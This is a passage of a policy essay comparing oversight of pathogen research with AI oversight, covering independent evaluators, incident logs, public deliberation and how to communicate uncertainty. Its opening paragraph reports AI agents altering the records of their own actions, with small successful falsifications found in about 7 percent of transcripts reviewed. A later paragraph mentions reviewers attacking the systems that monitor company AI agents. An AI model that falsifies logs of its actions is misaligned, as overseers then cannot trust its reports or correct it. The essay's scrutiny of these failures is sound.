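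The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. The logs need protection from the agents as well as from the company. The agents in July worked on ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR and Redwood evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack.

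### Give the assessment to people with nothing to gain

In 2014 Lipsitch and Inglesby asked that people with no personal stake in the outcome direct the risk assessment of dangerous virus experiments, as in peer review. They thought the assessment's credibility would depend on how objective it looked as well as how rigorous it was. Both sides have less reason to dismiss an unwelcome answer if they can't point to a personal motive behind it.

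The best evidence that a financial stake matters comes from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories that changed the rules for some of them. A central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

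Reviewers of pathogen research and AI have rarely had that kind of protection:

| | Who chooses the reviewers | Can they stop the work? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 pathogen committee | The health department | No, the funding agency decides | Almost nothing, not even their names |
| 2026 pathogen body | The funding agencies | No, the funding agency decides | Their names and an annual report |
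| Embedded AI evaluators | The company | No | A report from which the company can cut confidential material |

In 2023, Lipsitch, Inglesby and 25 other signatories were still asking for better oversight. In Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues, *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO*, they accepted that scientists should be the first to flag their own risky experiments, because they know the work best. They wanted the government to then review those experiments independently and publish anonymised examples of its decisions, so that other scientists could learn what the limits were. They warned that weak oversight might lead to an accident and then to "unreasonable or knee-jerk restrictions on science". Sweeping restrictions came three years later, although nobody had proved that an accident had happened.

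Outside reviewers have found problems that AI companies missed. In early 2026, METR sent a researcher to Anthropic for three weeks. In October, it reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, done with someone from Redwood. In both cases, the reviewers attacked the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found new weaknesses. METR takes no payment for such assessments, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the Hugging Face investigation.

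The law requires little outside evaluation. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to use independent evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The White House accord provides for auditors only through a promise that Trump called "morally binding". Blumenthal answered that a company could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). OpenAI says it wants Congress to require independent assessments and incident reports (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*).

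Reviewers with no financial stake still have opinions. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI under human control, and few people who think the danger is imaginary join such an organisation. Someone who doubts the danger could object to METR's reviewers much as virologists objected to epidemiologists. People who know enough to assess a frontier model have nearly always taken a side, so it may be more realistic to appoint reviewers from both sides and publish their disagreements than to look for neutral reviewers.

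In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. Manufacturers help with the technical work, but the board decides what to investigate and publishes the findings. A similar board for AI would solve much of the access problem, though it would still depend on presidents not interfering with it. In May 2025, Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, a Democrat, before his term had ended.

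### Argue about it in public

M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, thinks the virologists' main mistake was to treat a political question as a technical one. His essay in The New Atlantis compares their experiments with drug trials, where patients agree to take part and long-established rules protect them. An experiment that could start a pandemic endangers everyone without their consent, and no comparable rules exist. He argues that how much risk people should accept for the sake of knowledge is a moral question, which scientists can inform but can't answer for everyone else.

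Both camps of scientists argued as if a good enough risk-benefit analysis would settle the gain-of-function dispute. According to Mills, the virologists constantly lobbied and advised governments but did not make their case to the public. Doing so would have forced them to compromise, but he thinks the resulting policy might have lasted. When Trump returned to office, they had few defenders outside the profession. One critic of the research told Mills that the virologists had overlooked the chance of a second Trump victory, much as they had overlooked the chance of a laboratory leak.

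This explains well why the 2024 policy was so easy to discard. It's less convincing as a way to avoid partisanship, because the dispute was least partisan in its most technical phase. Senators didn't split by party over the ferret experiments, and the dispute became partisan when politicians and television hosts took an interest.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, described a similar case in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013). Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex, and both have vaccines. The hepatitis B vaccine became routine in the US with little controversy, mostly through doctors and health agencies. The manufacturer of the HPV vaccine pushed state legislatures to make it compulsory for schoolgirls, so many parents first heard of it in a political fight, and opinion divided along cultural lines. The comparison is imperfect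 because American doctors give the hepatitis B vaccine mainly to babies, but it suggests that people's first encounter with a question can determine whether they see it as partisan.

Mills could answer that politicians would eventually have found out about gain-of-function research anyway, and that it would have been better if they had done so before millions of people died. There is also evidence that public discussion can bring the parties closer under good conditions. In 2019, researchers brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend, where they read balanced briefings, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned experts from both sides. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that Republicans and Democrats moved much closer on policy and disliked each other less, compared with a similar group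 who stayed at home.

A long weekend meeting away from partisan news is very unlike a Senate hearing or an election campaign, and 160 million voters can't all attend one. But governments could use such meetings to decide how much risk from AI the public will accept. They should arguably hold them soon, because election spending and the president's "hoax" post have already begun to shape people's positions on AI. Virologists had eight years between the ferret experiments and COVID-19 to make their case while few politicians had taken a position.

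### Admit doubt, and choose the messenger

Admitting uncertainty about a number seems to reduce people's trust less than scientists often fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants saw only a figure for unemployment or migration, while others were also told that it was uncertain. A numerical range barely reduced trust. A verbal warning that the true number might be higher or lower reduced it more, though still not much.

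Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, compared 48 experiments and found that error ranges usually did no harm, whereas telling people that scientists disagreed or contradicted one another often did. Experts disagree about the risks of both gain-of-function research and AI. A forecaster who says "between 2 and 10 percent" may lose little trust, but a reader who learns that another expert says 0.1 percent may stop listening to both.

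Hiding the doubt can lower trust, however. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openly describing a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't persuade people to take the vaccine either, and it lowered trust and made them more likely to believe conspiracy theories. This is some of the best evidence against the approach of the 2020 *Lancet* letter, whose signatories tried to stop conspiracy theories by denying that there was anything to discuss.

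Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, found a similar trade-off in experiments on pandemic forecasts with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down uncertainty could win support at first, but when the forecast later changed, some of that gain disappeared and trust could fall. Scientists who expect to be corrected do better to admit uncertainty early.

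Admitting a mistake also seems fairly safe. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two experiments with about 700 people, in which participants trusted researchers who criticised their own earlier work more than those who didn't. But the participants had no party loyalty at stake. When *The Lancet* published Peter Daszak's longer disclosure in 2021, people who already suspected him could treat it as a confession.

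Opponents can exploit honesty about uncertainty in the same way, but the experiments mostly didn't include opponents. Participants usually read one message and answered questions immediately, without hearing a politician claim that the scientists had admitted they knew nothing. A company that opposes a safety rule could quote every "we're not sure" from its supporters. Scientists can reduce the problem by saying what they would do despite their uncertainty.

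Who speaks may matter more. In the seven-country experiment on pandemic plans, people divided less when the parties proposed a plan together. Pink, Chu and colleagues (*Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, 2021) showed about 1,500 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccine by Republican politicians, one by Democrats, or neither. Those who saw the Republican endorsement were about 6 percent more willing to be vaccinated than those who saw neither. The Democratic endorsement made Republicans less likely to encourage others to get the vaccine.

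Messengers can also change beliefs about a risk. Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues (*Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising*, 2021) tested a month of online advertisements in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers whom conservatives might trust. Republicans there became several percentage points more likely to think that climate change was happening, that humans were causing it and that it was harmful.

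Some conservatives, including Hawley, already warn about AI, but scientists can't choose them or decide what they say. Hawley's call for strict liability puts him at odds with much of his party. The Republican Joe Borelli wants compulsory incident reports, as many Democrats do. But his Washington Examiner article makes the idea attractive to conservative readers by presenting AI as a repeat of Fauci's recklessness, which would put off most Democrats. Senator Jon Ossoff did the reverse when he warned of extinction as part of an attack on tech billionaires, who mostly support Trump. Borelli and Ossoff may each persuade their own side that AI is dangerous while teaching it to blame the other party.
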